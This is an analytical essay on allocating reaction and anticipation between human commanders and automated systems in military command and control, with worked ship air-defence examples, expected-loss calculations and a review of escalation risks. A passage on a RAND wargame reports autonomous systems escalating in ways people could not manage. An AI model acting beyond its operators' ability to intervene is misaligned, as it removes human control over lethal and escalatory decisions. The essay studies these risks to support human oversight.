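# Dividing Reaction and Anticipation Between Commanders and Machines in Military Command and Control

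## Reacting, anticipating and the parts of a command system

Military command and control (C2) consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces. It must deal with both events that have happened and events that may happen. When a warship's radar detects an anti-ship missile coming over the horizon, the ship's defences have perhaps a minute, sometimes less, to identify the threat, choose a decoy or an interceptor and fire. Elsewhere in the same force, a commander is deciding whether the ship should be close to a strait tomorrow that an enemy may try to block, or further back, where fewer missiles can reach it. That decision can take all afternoon, but it depends on a guess about the enemy, and a bad guess can put the ship where even fast defences are not enough to protect it.

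Automated equipment already handles much of the missile defence on many ships, and armed forces want artificial intelligence (AI) in the rest of command and control (C2) too. In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) complain that most doctrine and research treats AI as a way to respond faster and gives less thought to whether a fast response serves the country's strategic interest. The underlying design problem is how to divide reacting and anticipating between human commanders and machines, and how each division affects the speed of decisions and the force's ability to adapt. Engineers call this function allocation, which means deciding which tasks people do, which machines do and which they share.

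### Command, control and two kinds of duty

Alberts and Nissen (2009), in *Toward Harmonizing Command and Control with Organization and Management Theory*, trace the phrase "command and control" to a section title in *The Art of War* by the nineteenth-century theorist Jomini. It became a technical term only in the mid-twentieth century, when President Truman told General MacArthur to take command and control of the forces. Writers then had to explain what "control" added to "command". Some said that command is what the commander does and control is the staff's work of turning the commander's will into instructions. Others called command an art and control a science. Both views roughly agree that command sets aims and gives authority, while control steers and monitors execution. For example, a commander exercises command by ordering that the strait be kept open, and control includes checking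 that ships reach their stations and sending a replacement when one breaks down.

Both command and control can involve reacting or anticipating. For example, a commander who changes the aim after a surprise is reacting, while a staff officer whose control work includes spotting a fuel shortage two days ahead is anticipating. It therefore helps to distinguish reactive responsibility, the duty to detect and respond to events that have occurred, from proactive responsibility, the duty to foresee events and prepare for, prevent or exploit them before they occur.

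Official definitions of C2 give designers little help in dividing reaction or anticipation between commanders and machines. Alberts and Nissen point out that many still focus on the commander's authority and leave out what has to be done. In *The Anatomy of Command and Control*, written at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Niven (2021) expects current doctrinal definitions to fit future C2 systems badly. He instead defines C2 by its purpose, as the relationships and activities that keep collective action purposeful, coherent and effective. A definition built from activities suits function allocation better because designers can assign activities to machines.

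Simpson and colleagues use C2 for the theatre level, where a headquarters allocates forces across a region of operations, and they exclude the C2 of single vehicles and small units. Their warnings about automation so apply most directly to the commander choosing tomorrow's position and less to the ship's own defences, although they use a missile-defence case in one of their arguments.

### Correcting an error and acting on a prediction

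Control theory, the engineering study of how to keep a system in a wanted state, calls reacting to an error "feedback control" and acting on a prediction "feedforward control". A helmsman who sees the ship drift off course and turns the wheel is using feedback control. If the helmsman knows that the tide will push the ship east and steers west beforehand, that is feedforward control.

Let r be the wanted heading and y the measured one. A simple feedback rule makes the correction u = K(r − y), where K fixes how strongly to respond. The rule makes no correction until there is an error, so the system must be able to survive the first one. A simple feedforward rule makes the correction u = −F(d), where d is the forecast disturbance and F is a model of how much rudder will cancel it. This rule can keep the ship on course throughout, but it needs a good model and can't correct a wrong forecast.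 Engineers usually combine the two.

*Dynamic Decision Making in Command and Control* (Brehmer, 2000) applies the distinction between feedback and feedforward control to war, treating a plan as feedforward control that turns into feedback control once the force meets the enemy. Reactive responsibility rests mainly on feedback and proactive responsibility mainly on feedforward, but a single task often contains both. A launcher that fires decoys whenever a missile appears is running a feedback rule, but somebody approved that rule months earlier, based on a prediction of which missiles would come and how they would fly. This approval is an example of pre-authorisation, a human decision made before the event that lets a machine act when stated conditions are met. The machine's reaction therefore depends on a human forecast, and if the forecast was poor, the machine will react promptly and wrongly.

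Better sensors and better forecasts both reduce uncertainty, up to a point. Alberts and Nissen, drawing on the military historian Martin van Creveld, observe that an organisation short of information can also redesign itself, or the task, to need less. For example, a commander who cannot find out whether the enemy will block the strait can sometimes choose a position that is tolerable either way.

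### Boyd's loop and Brehmer's revision

In his collected briefings, *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, US Air Force colonel John Boyd described decision-making in conflict as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act (OODA). On the ship, the radar detects a fast, low contact. The operators work out that it is a missile heading for them. Someone chooses a response, the launcher fires, and the radar shows the result, which starts the loop again.

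Boyd meant the loop as part of a theory of winning, in which a system survives by adapting to its environment faster than the enemy does and, other things being equal, the side that completes the loop faster wins. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), traces these ideas into the network-centric warfare concepts that the United States and NATO countries developed from the mid-1990s. Those concepts combined information superiority, shared awareness and precision strike to shorten decision cycles.

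The popular four-box version leaves out most of what Boyd put into the second step, orientation. In his full diagram, orientation draws on cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience and new information, and includes the work of analysing and combining them. Boyd also labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test". His diagram has both feedback arrows and arrows marked "feed forward". The latter carry the result of one step to the next, and are easily confused with feedforward in engineering, which means a correction made in advance of a disturbance. Any predictive part of the loop lies in orientation and in the idea that a decision is a hypothesis about what will work.

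*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) uses this fuller version of the loop to argue against automated command. It argues that observations mean little without the context that orientation supplies, and that machine-learning models work in isolation from that context. The article also reports that Boyd's critics find the loop useful for air-to-air combat but of little use for nuclear brinkmanship, civil wars or insurgencies, and doubt that anyone could test it by the standards of social science. Its defenders answer that Boyd offered an analogy for how commanders think and never meant it as a tested model. That seems a fair reading of Boyd, but while an analogy can suggest where to look in a headquarters, it cannot settle whether that headquarters would do better by deciding faster.

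Brehmer had a more practical objection to Boyd's OODA loop. In a 2005 paper he proposed a dynamic OODA (DOODA) loop, which Simpson and colleagues later used as the basis of their own model. By their account, he argued that Boyd's loop omits the command concept (the commander's basic idea of how the force will accomplish its mission), planning, the exit criteria that end an operation, and the delays in the system. Without these, almost the only thing left to improve is the time each loop takes, so speed seems to be the aim.

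Automating a decision helps most when deciding takes up a large share of the total delay. Suppose a staff needs one hour to decide on new positions, the ships need eight hours to reach them, and reports of the effect take another three. A machine that halves the decision time saves half an hour out of twelve. If the staff used its new speed to issue fresh orders every half hour, it might do harm by correcting problems that the first order was already solving. Automation helps much more against an incoming missile, because the launcher and the decoy need only seconds and a person's half-minute of thought may be the longest delay in the loop.

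### Stages of automation, and what silence means

"Automating the decision" is itself too coarse a phrase. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, split a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

- information acquisition, in which sensors collect and sort data;
- information analysis, in which somebody or something works out what the data mean, including what is likely to happen next;
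- decision selection, the choice among possible responses;
- action implementation, the carrying out of the choice.

On the ship, a computer may turn radar returns into a track, which is an object that sensors are following, whether or not anyone has identified it. The same computer may estimate that the track is hostile. An officer may still choose the weapon, and the launcher then aims and fires by itself. These stages resemble Boyd's four steps, closely so for simple tasks. But analysis here is narrower than Boyd's orientation, which also covers experience and culture that no sensor feed contains.

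For decisions and actions, the same paper uses a ten-step scale, running from a machine that offers no help to one that ignores the human altogether. The steps that matter most for C2 are in the middle. When a human must approve, the machine proposes an action and waits, so no weapon fires without a response. When the human has only a veto, the machine goes ahead unless the human stops it within a limited time. When the machine only informs the human after it has acted, the human may prevent the next shot but not the one already fired. Describing what happens if the human does nothing is more exact than saying that the human is "in" or "on" the loop, as military writers often do.

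Requiring an officer's approval before the machine fires guards against firing at the wrong object, but it fails when the officer is slow, absent or out of contact. Letting the machine fire unless the officer vetoes it avoids that delay, but this fails when the machine is wrong and the officer has not yet understood why. If the time allowed for a veto is shorter than a person needs to grasp the situation, the officer is in effect only being notified.

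The stage that is automated matters as much as the level of automation. An officer may keep full authority to approve the weapon's use and still depend on a machine for every track on the screen. Simpson and colleagues argue that human approval of a recommendation does not remove the risk in strategic decisions, because the recommendation depends on how other automated components processed the data. They call this a transference of risk to the system's inputs.

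### What agility includes besides speed

Decision agility is the ability to make timely and suitable decisions as circumstances change. The idea owes much to David Alberts, a researcher at the US Department of Defense. Simpson and colleagues adopt his definition, which says a command system is agile if it can bring about, cope with or exploit changes in its situation. Coping with a change is reactive, while bringing one about is proactive. Exploiting a change can be either, depending on whether anyone anticipated it.

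Alberts divided agility into six elements, which Simpson and colleagues define roughly as follows. Responsiveness is the ability to respond to a change, whether a threat or an opportunity. Flexibility is having more than one way to accomplish a task. Adaptability is the ability to change one's organisation or structure to suit the challenge. Versatility, or robustness, is the ability to perform acceptably at a new or much altered task. Innovativeness is the ability to come up with new tactics or methods. Resilience is the ability to absorb damage and return to normal operation.

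Speed is mostly a matter of responsiveness. A force that works only on speed will become more responsive but may well lose some of the other elements, for instance if it cuts spare equipment or alternative procedures that slow it down. Simpson and colleagues warn against optimising C2 for a single objective for this reason. They concede that optimisation as a mathematical method is not at fault, since it can also balance conflicting aims.

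The vocabulary is not settled. A handbook from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States notes that people often use "adaptability" and "agility" interchangeably. It uses "agility" because the word adds ease and timeliness to the capacity to adjust. Alberts treats adaptability as one of six parts of agility. A separate word, "adaptiveness", is useful for a command system's ability to change its own organisation, rules or methods. A ship's defences can be very fast but lack adaptiveness if the rules they run on cannot change during a campaign. SAS-085, a NATO research group on C2 agility, treated the need for such change as a core tenet because missions and the coalitions that carry them out differ so much that they call for different approaches to C2.

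### Reactive and proactive properties in the table of Simpson and colleagues

Simpson and colleagues add antifragility to Alberts's list. They fear a "fragility trap", in which a force delegates C2 functions to AI, becomes very good at handling situations covered in the AI's training, and fails catastrophically in one that was not. Their remedy draws on the essayist Nassim Taleb, who coined "antifragility" to mean gaining from shocks rather than merely surviving them. For Taleb, the harm to a fragile system accelerates as shocks grow, while a robust or resilient system has little to gain or lose from them. An antifragile system comes out stronger because it learns from a shock and then prepares for a worse one, which Taleb calls overcompensation. The approach also includes deliberately stressing the system to find its weak points.

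From these two sources they compile seven properties that a command system should have, and mark each as reactive, proactive or both.

| Property | Relation to Alberts's list | Effect when circumstances change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | Included | The system changes itself and recovers; a similar shock later does less harm | Reactive |
| Responsiveness | Included | A rapid response limits the fall in performance | Both |
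| Flexibility (optionality) | Included, with Taleb's idea of keeping options open | A choice of responses limits losses and allows gains | Proactive |
| Innovativeness (overcompensation) | Included, with overcompensation added | The system learns and can survive harsher shocks than before | Both |
| Memory and feedback | New | Stored experience improves performance over time | Reactive |
| Resilience | Included | Performance stays above a minimum and returns to normal | Reactive |
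| Versatility (robustness) | Included | Performance remains satisfactory even under extreme conditions | Reactive |

Flexibility is the only property labeled purely proactive, presumably because options must exist before anyone needs them. A ship can choose between decoys and interceptors only if it sailed with both on board. Responsiveness gets both labels because its definition covers responses of either kind. Innovativeness also gets both, since a crew may invent a tactic after a near miss or try one out in an exercise before any enemy makes it necessary.

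Some of the other labels are open to dispute. A robust ship withstands a hit because its builders expected hits, so versatility could be called proactive on the same grounds as flexibility. Memory is reactive in that the lesson follows the event, but a force stores lessons for the next event. The labels appear to mark when a property takes effect, but a designer also needs to know when somebody has to do the work. The grouping is also inconsistent, because the paper's text counts the last three rows as elements of antifragility, yet resilience and versatility both come from Alberts's account of agility. The table is a synthesis of earlier literature, with no experiment behind the labels, and is best used as a checklist of what a C2 design might neglect.

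The table classifies properties of the whole command system, people and machines together, so its four reactive labels and one proactive label do not assign reaction to machines and anticipation to people. For example, resilience after a hit may depend on sailors running emergency cables by hand, while flexibility may come from software that produces more courses of action (candidate plans) than a staff could write in the time available. Simpson and colleagues allocate tasks between humans and machines according to the need for speed and the consequences of failure, without using the labels.

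### Doing the task, holding authority and answering for the result

Responsibility is difficult to allocate between commanders and machines partly because the word can mean doing a task, having authority over it, or answering for the result. Military language often does not distinguish between these meanings. On its blog, the defence software company Systematic paraphrases NATO's definition of control as a commander's authority over certain activities that also "encompasses the responsibility for implementing orders or directives". The blog is a weak authority on doctrine, but its wording is typical in combining the right to direct the work with the duty to get it done.

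Suppose the ship's defences, running under pre-authorisation, fire an interceptor and hit an airliner. The machine carried out the task of detecting the track, classifying it, choosing a weapon and launching. The authority belonged to the captain, who had switched the system to automatic, and to the superior who had approved the rules. People must also answer for the result, though it may take an inquiry to settle which people. Obvious candidates include the captain, the officers who wrote the firing conditions and the officials who accepted the system into service.

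A machine can do all or part of a task, and it can act within authority that a person has granted and can withdraw. It cannot answer for its actions before a court martial, because it has no rank to lose and cannot be held liable. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* treats commanders' intentions, the rules of law and engagement, and moral leadership as things that machines cannot supply. That argument is persuasive about authority and answerability, but much less so about doing the task itself, since a launcher can release a decoy on time without moral leadership.

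Giving a machine "reactive responsibility" can therefore only mean giving it the reactive tasks and a bounded permission to act. Replacing human approval with a veto, or a veto with notification, widens that permission but does not change who is answerable. The result can be dangerous, and it can also be unfair, because an officer with ten seconds to stop a launch may have to answer for it without having had a real chance to prevent it.

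The same separation applies to anticipation, where it is easier to miss. If a forecasting program rates a blockade of the strait unlikely and the commander moves the ship away, the program has done part of the anticipating. But the commander held the authority to move the ship and will have to explain the decision if the blockade comes. A design document that lists one owner per task, or lists "the system" as the owner, does not establish who holds the authority and who will answer for the decision.

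## Sorting decisions by time available and cost of error

The designer needs a list of the decisions the command system makes before anyone can record who performs each task, who holds authority over it and who answers for it. "Air defence" is too broad for this list because it covers several decisions, and a machine may suit only some of them. They include whether a radar return is a track, whether the track is hostile, whether an interceptor is better than a decoy, whether the ship should fire, and whether it should stop firing.

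Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025), in *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, propose marking a description of the system with decision points, where a person or machine has a choice of action, and responsibility points, where a person or machine identifies the consequences of a choice. For example, the launcher's software on one ship may choose the weapon, while only a controller on another ship can see that the weapon will cross an air route, so a list of decision points alone would miss the controller.

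For each decision, the designer then asks four questions:

1. How much time remains for deciding after detection and execution have taken their share? This is the time budget.
2. What does it cost to act wrongly, and what does it cost to fail to act?
3. Can anyone undo the error, and how soon?
4. How familiar is the situation to the machine's makers and to the people who might decide instead?

The time available and the harm an error would do depend on circumstances as well as on the decision. Firing at a fast, low track in the open sea during a war carries different risks from firing at one beside a busy air route in peacetime, so the two cases need separate entries.

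### Fitts's list and its limits

An older method assigns work according to what people and machines each do better. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed people as better at noticing faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. It listed machines as better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine work, computing, and doing many things at once. Dividing C2 work this way would assign fast reactions to machines and most anticipation to people, which is still a reasonable first guess.

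Some entries are out of date, since software now finds patterns in images and radar data that people miss. The list's main weakness is that it is static, which updating the entries would not fix. Abbass (2019), in *Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence*, describes three static allocation methods, taken from earlier work by Rouse and Rouse. Comparison allocation gives each function to the better performer, as a reader of Fitts's list would. Leftover allocation automates everything engineers can automate and leaves the rest to people. Economic allocation automates a function only if doing so is worth the cost.

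Abbass objects that all three methods assume the suitability of people and machines stays the same throughout a mission. An officer who classifies tracks well with three on the screen may do it badly with thirty. He also objects that the methods treat people as machines, which can leave operators with dull work, and that the designer decides everything without the operator. Leftover allocation looks especially risky in C2 because the work that engineers cannot automate may be rare and difficult, and a crew that does only that work will get little practice before it arises.

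Comparison allocation also leaves out whether the better performer can finish in time. An officer may be much better than a machine at telling a missile from an airliner, but that skill is useless if the missile hits before the officer decides.

### Working out the time budget

Take an invented ship with a radar antenna 20 m above the sea and an anti-ship missile that flies at 5 m. The curve of the earth hides the missile until it is fairly close. A common approximation for the range at which the radar can first see it is

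R = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂),

where R is in kilometres and the heights of antenna and missile are in metres. Here R = 4.12(4.47 + 2.24), or 27.6 km. Suppose that the ship must intercept the missile by the time it is 5 km away. The missile then flies 22.6 km between appearing over the horizon and reaching the last acceptable point of interception.

If v is the missile's speed, the time budget is

B = (R − 5 km)/v − detection time − interceptor time.

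Let detection take 8 s and let the interceptor need 5.6 s to reach the missile.

| | Missile at 900 m/s | Missile at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from horizon to 5 km | 25.1 s | 75.3 s |
| Detection | 8 s | 8 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Time budget | about 11.5 s | about 62 s |
| Human decisions possible at 15 s each | none | four in sequence |

One officer can therefore deal with four slow missiles that appear together, but not five. The officer cannot finish a decision in time against even one fast missile.

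Abbass defines time criticality in much the same way, with a function becoming time critical as the gap between the time available and the time needed approaches zero. His example is an autopilot that predicts weather it cannot handle. Five minutes' warning gives the pilot time to get over the surprise, understand the situation and prepare, but five seconds' warning does not. The time needed also varies with the person. An officer who has watched a track develop may need less than 15 s, while one just woken by an alarm will need more.

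The force can also change how much time it has. Raising the antenna to 30 m moves the horizon out to 31.8 km and gives about 16 s against the fast missile, just enough for one human decision. Halving the detection time instead gives 15.5 s, also just enough. A radar aircraft at 3,000 m would have a horizon of about 235 km, and if its radar could detect the missile at that distance, the ship would have about four minutes. The commander could also keep the ship out of the missile's range. A designer's finding that there is no time for a human decision therefore applies only to one arrangement of sensors and ships, and may partly result from a choice a commander made the day before.

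An enemy can also shorten the time available for a decision. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), AI speeds up war, which makes AI more necessary, until people can no longer assess the battlefield and must cede decisions to machines. This is plausible for missiles and cyberattacks but less so for moving ships, since a faster staff does not shorten a ship's voyage.

If a person has too little time to decide on each track, that alone doesn't justify having the machine fire, because the ship could also do nothing or use a less dangerous response. The choice among these depends on how much harm each possible error would do.

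### Comparing wrong engagements with misses

Suppose either a machine or an officer can decide whether the ship fires. A wrong engagement means firing at something harmless, and a miss means failing to stop a hostile missile. The following figures are invented.

| | Wrong engagements, as a share of harmless tracks | Misses, as a share of hostile tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 2% | 5% |
| Human | 0.5% | 40% |
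| Cost of each error | 300 | 100 |

The officer misses so many because the decision often comes too late. The officer is also only a quarter as likely to fire at a harmless track.

Let p be the chance that a given track is hostile. The expected loss, meaning the average cost per track over many similar tracks, is

machine: 0.05 × 100p + 0.02 × 300(1 − p) = 6 − p

human: 0.40 × 100p + 0.005 × 300(1 − p) = 1.5 + 38.5p.

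The two are equal when 39.5p = 4.5, so the machine is better only when p exceeds about 11%.

| Chance that the track is hostile | Machine's expected loss | Human's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.1 | 36.2 |
| 11.4% | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.1% | 6.0 | 1.5 |

When 90% of tracks are hostile, as might be the case for a ship under attack far from any air route, the officer's delay makes the expected harm from leaving the decision to the officer about seven times that from leaving it to the machine. When only 0.1% are hostile, the machine's expected harm is about four times the officer's. Out of 1,000 such tracks, 999 are harmless, and the machine would fire at about 20 of those and the officer at about five. No navy would accept either figure in peacetime, so the better of the two options may still be a bad one.

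Only p changes from row to row, while the machine's performance and the officer's stay the same. Somebody has to estimate p before the track appears, usually from intelligence about the enemy and knowledge of local traffic. The right allocation for a reactive task therefore depends on a forecast, and a commander who wrongly expects war may hand the decision to the machine when doing so is most dangerous.

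The result also depends heavily on the costs. If a wrong engagement costs 3,000 because it could start a war, the machine is better only above 56%. If the response is a decoy and a false alarm costs 1, the machine is better above roughly 0.04%, assuming the same error rates. A designer who sorts decisions by response as well as by threat could therefore let the machine launch decoys in nearly all circumstances while an officer keeps control of the interceptors.

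Having an officer approve a machine's recommendations may not reduce errors. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.27 for decision tasks. The pair did better than either partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was the stronger performer, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. A trained crew may not behave like the participants in these experiments, but a designer should still measure the pair's error rates and list them in their own row.

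### Reversibility and familiarity

A single figure for the severity of an error can hide whether the force can repair the loss. If the ship launches a decoy when there is no threat, the crew can reload. If the commander moves the ship away from the strait and changes the plan two hours later, the ship can turn round, losing some time and fuel. But nobody can undo the shooting down of an airliner. The machine can act first and a person can correct it afterwards if an error would be easy to reverse, but if it would be irreversible, any human check has to come before the action, and the time available determines whether this is possible.

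Afroogh and colleagues sort tasks mainly by risk and complexity. They let AI act alone on simple tasks whose errors are minor and easy to reverse, and have people oversee all high-risk tasks. For tasks that are both risky and complex, people lead and the AI criticises their decisions. The scheme also considers users' preferences and the type of task, but not the time available. Dispensing medication, one of its examples of a simple, high-risk task, can usually wait for a pharmacist's check. Firing at a 900 m/s missile may be just as simple and risky, but cannot wait for someone to check it. A navy that adopted the scheme unchanged would require an approval that its officers could not give in time.

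Familiarity matters because error rates come from past cases. Simpson and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sorts enemy behaviour into four groups, one of them "probable attack". The program gives each new observation the label of the closest group. If the enemy does something that fits none of the four, the program will still apply one of their labels and, depending on how it converts distance into likelihood, may assign that label high confidence.

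The machine's 2% rate of wrong engagements may not hold for an unfamiliar track. If the true rate were 20% and the officer's rates stayed the same, the machine would be better only when p exceeded about 63%. The officer's rates would probably get worse too, and a designer may not know by how much. It is safer to work out the allocation for a range of plausible rates. If the allocation changes within that range, the designer needs better evidence or a less dangerous response.

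### The rule that Simpson and colleagues propose

Simpson and colleagues allocate C2 functions by the need for speed and the consequences of failure, and illustrate this rule with two cases involving hypersonic weapons. In defence against volleys of hypersonic missiles, speed matters more than strategic context, and doing nothing would be so bad that full AI control may be worth the risk of error. They do not extend this case for full AI control to approving a hypersonic attack, because context matters more than speed in that decision.

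The rule is easy to apply when a decision is urgent but an error would do little harm, or when an error would be grave but there is time to decide. In missile defence, decisions are urgent and errors are grave, and Simpson and colleagues argue for full AI control because of the harm that inaction would cause. Their example assumes that the incoming objects are missiles, which is like setting p close to 100% in the calculation above. When the identity of the tracks is in doubt, the harm of firing at something innocent must also be counted, and the case for full AI control is weaker than they suggest.

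Because needs change during a battle, they reject a fixed allocation and want adaptive logic. For this they draw on Abbass, who is also a co-author of their paper, so the agreement between the two works isn't independent support. Abbass uses the term automation allocation logic for the strategy that determines when a function should pass between a person and a machine, and he describes three versions:

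- critical event logic, in which a stated event triggers the handover;
- measurement-based logic, in which the system continuously measures something such as the operator's workload and acts on the result;
- modelling-based logic, in which a model of human performance predicts the operator's future workload and the handover depends on the prediction.

Simpson and colleagues prefer critical event logic for strategic decisions. On the ship, the start of a confirmed attack could be the event that passes control of the interceptors to the machine.

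Somebody must also have authority to approve the handover. Abbass bases the choice of approver on three factors: time criticality, the skill to judge whether the handover is right, and the severity of the consequences. If a person has no time to decide, either the machine must decide or the designers must work out the consequences of inaction. He wants analysis before the design stage to ensure that whoever judges the handover has the skill to do so. Handovers can also distract operators and disturb their grasp of the situation, so a rule that seems sensible may work badly if it triggers them often.

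Simpson and colleagues rate AI that makes sense of data as less risky than AI that makes decisions, because people add context before anyone acts. They expect a failed decision at the tactical level to do less harm than one at the strategic level, though they accept that tactical failures can cascade. They treat the assignment of functions as part of the command concept, so that the commander's intent and the country's objectives shape it. Sorting decisions is therefore a command decision that engineers should not make alone.

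Applied to the ship and its force, the four questions might give the following provisional result.

| Decision | Time budget | Cost and reversibility of error | Familiarity | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch decoys at a fast, low track | Seconds | Small, and the crew can reload | High | Machine |
| Fire interceptor at a 900 m/s track, wartime, open sea | About 11.5 s | Grave and final | Fairly high | Machine, with human pre-authorisation |
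| Fire interceptor at a 300 m/s track, peacetime, near an air route | About 62 s | Grave and final | Mixed | Human, with the machine preparing the shot |
| Move the ship away from the strait | Hours | Possibly grave, reversible for a time | Low | Human, with help from forecasts |
| Approve a missile attack | Usually hours | Strategic and final | Low | Human |

### Rare events and shared errors

Expected loss is an average, and Simpson and colleagues doubt that averages are a safe guide when a single error can ruin a country. They ask whether C2 is better off automating the use of deadly force based on an AI prediction with 99% confidence when the other 1% is likely to have irreversible strategic consequences. Over 100 such independent decisions, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

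In principle, the calculation can account for catastrophe by assigning it a large enough loss, but the average then depends almost entirely on how often catastrophic errors happen, which nobody knows. On the scale used above, where a miss is a loss of 100, suppose that a catastrophic error is a loss of 1,000,000 and happens once in 10,000 decisions. It adds 100 to the average loss per decision, far more than any figure in the earlier table. To be 95% confident that an error happens less often than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 relevant trials without one. Nobody has records of 30,000 outbreaks of war, and a simulation can supply that many relevant trials only if its designers have imagined the right events.

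Simpson and colleagues point out that an enemy in war seeks the strategy that will most shock the command system. An event that is rare in the test data may become common once the enemy learns that it causes the machine to make errors. Simpson and colleagues also argue that frequent retraining does not necessarily help, because developers can keep updating a model that stays wrong.

Following Taleb, they advise against relying on systems whose output has large consequences, and consider many smaller systems less fragile. This advice is sound only if the smaller systems fail independently. Suppose 20 ships each face one harmless track, and each has a 2% chance of firing at it. The expected number of wrong engagements is 0.4 whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more ships fire is less than two in a trillion. If all 20 ships run the same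 software and share one flaw, there could be a 2% chance that all of them fire.

If harm grows in proportion to the number of wrong engagements, the average loss is 120 whether errors are independent or shared. But harm may grow faster than that, because 20 simultaneous engagements look far more like a deliberate attack than one does. If it grows with the square of the number, the average loss is about 166 for independent errors and 2,400 for shared errors. Comparing one machine with one officer can't show this difference.

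Human errors can also coincide, because crews share training, doctrine and sometimes the same misleading display, but they are less likely to be identical than errors from copies of the same software. Simpson and colleagues suggest that using several specialised algorithms makes the sense-making part of a C2 system more robust, since one may catch what another misses. This helps if the algorithms have different blind spots, which is hard to ensure when developers train them on the same data.

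### Escalation between two automated sides

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) distinguishes accidental escalation, in which a state commits an escalatory act without intending to, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts intentionally but unknowingly crosses the other side's red line. A launcher that fires because of a fault could cause accidental escalation. If it correctly identifies and shoots down an enemy drone that the enemy considered off limits, it could cause inadvertent escalation, even though the expected-loss calculation would count the engagement as a success.

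Simpson and colleagues also consider what could happen if both sides automate. They draw on Wallace's book on Clausewitz and AI, which compares automated military decisions to the trading algorithms behind recent stock market "flash crashes". The algorithms acted too quickly for people to intervene, and prices collapsed. Two highly automated armed forces might similarly fall into a high-intensity war within milliseconds.

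A simple feedback model shows how this could happen. Suppose side A answers each attack with one 1.5 times as strong, and side B answers with one 0.8 times as strong. Each full exchange multiplies the strength of the attacks by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so ten exchanges multiply it by about six, even though B's engineers could reasonably call their rule restrained. If B answered with attacks 0.6 times as strong, the product would be 0.9 and the fighting would die down. Neither side can find the product by testing only its own system. If each exchange takes two seconds, all ten take 20 seconds.

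The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged existing Defense Department procedures capable of ensuring that the United States fields safe and reliable autonomous weapons, and it opposed a global ban. It also warned that unchecked global use could cause unintended escalation. These positions are compatible because good national testing can make one country's weapons reliable without showing how they will interact with another's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that well-tested systems can produce catastrophic outcomes when deployed together.

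The comparison with markets has limits. Trading algorithms deal with one another constantly, while opposing forces may watch each other for years without firing. Missiles also take minutes to fly and ships take hours to move, so a timescale of milliseconds is realistic for software but much less so for a war at sea. However, an exchange can suspend trading and cancel some of the trades, whereas no neutral authority can halt two navies and no one can reverse the deaths.

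The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a wargame to find out whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if decisions were made at that speed. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. Yuna Wong describes the scenario in an interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (RAND, 2020). China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

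The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong recalls that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. Before the game, the researchers had speculated that robots might destroy only each other and nobody would much care. Instead the fighting killed people, and Wong says it was "a different game after that".

Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. A government might likewise give a decision to a machine to look determined, even when neither the time available nor the cost of error justifies it. Its opponent may also read a setting chosen for purely technical reasons as a threat.

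Wong and colleagues call their report exploratory and recommend further wargames. One game about imagined future machines can show a believable route to escalation, but not how often real forces would take it. The players' use of autonomy as a signal is probably the more dependable finding because it came from what people chose to do, whereas the machines' behaviour depended on assumptions about systems that did not yet exist.

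Burgess Laird, a contributor to the RAND report, develops the argument in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A state that fears losing at machine speed may strike first. Once fighting starts, military action may outpace political decisions and leave leaders no time to exchange signals or look for a way out. A weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity may also attack during a pause that the enemy meant as an offer of restraint. These are reasoned predictions about the United States and Russia, and they add no experimental evidence to the wargame's. Designers can easily overlook the last risk, that firing at a hostile target can be the wrong decision if holding fire would have ended the battle.

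*A Stable Nuclear Future?* observes that accidents have often increased tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. That record should lower estimates of the danger from a single mistaken shot. But it comes largely from crises in which people had time to ask what an accident meant, so it may be of little use for judging exchanges that end too quickly for that.

The feedback model suggests a practical distinction between two kinds of automatic response. Shooting down an incoming missile gives the enemy little new to respond to, while firing at the ship or base that launched it gives them a great deal. A force can automate interception and still require a person to approve any shot at the launcher. This would make counter-attacks somewhat slower but give leaders more time to decide whether they want a war.

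### People in unfamiliar situations

Simpson and colleagues concede that human commanders face similar problems when a situation is new. Lessons from military history may even make new situations harder for them to think about. Air defence crews have also misread unfamiliar situations. A fair test therefore compares the machine with real officers, who may be tired, frightened or trained for the previous war. Simpson and colleagues conclude that people and AI should work as a team in which each makes up for the other's weaknesses, though the meta-analysis of 106 experiments suggests that such teams also need testing.

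A person can sometimes notice that none of the expected categories fits, and then wait, ask another headquarters or try something that is not on the list. An officer considering a missile attack may have hours to do this, but an officer facing a 900 m/s missile has 11.5 s. The warning about rare events is therefore a strong argument against automating the approval of an attack, but a much weaker one against automating a ship's last defence.

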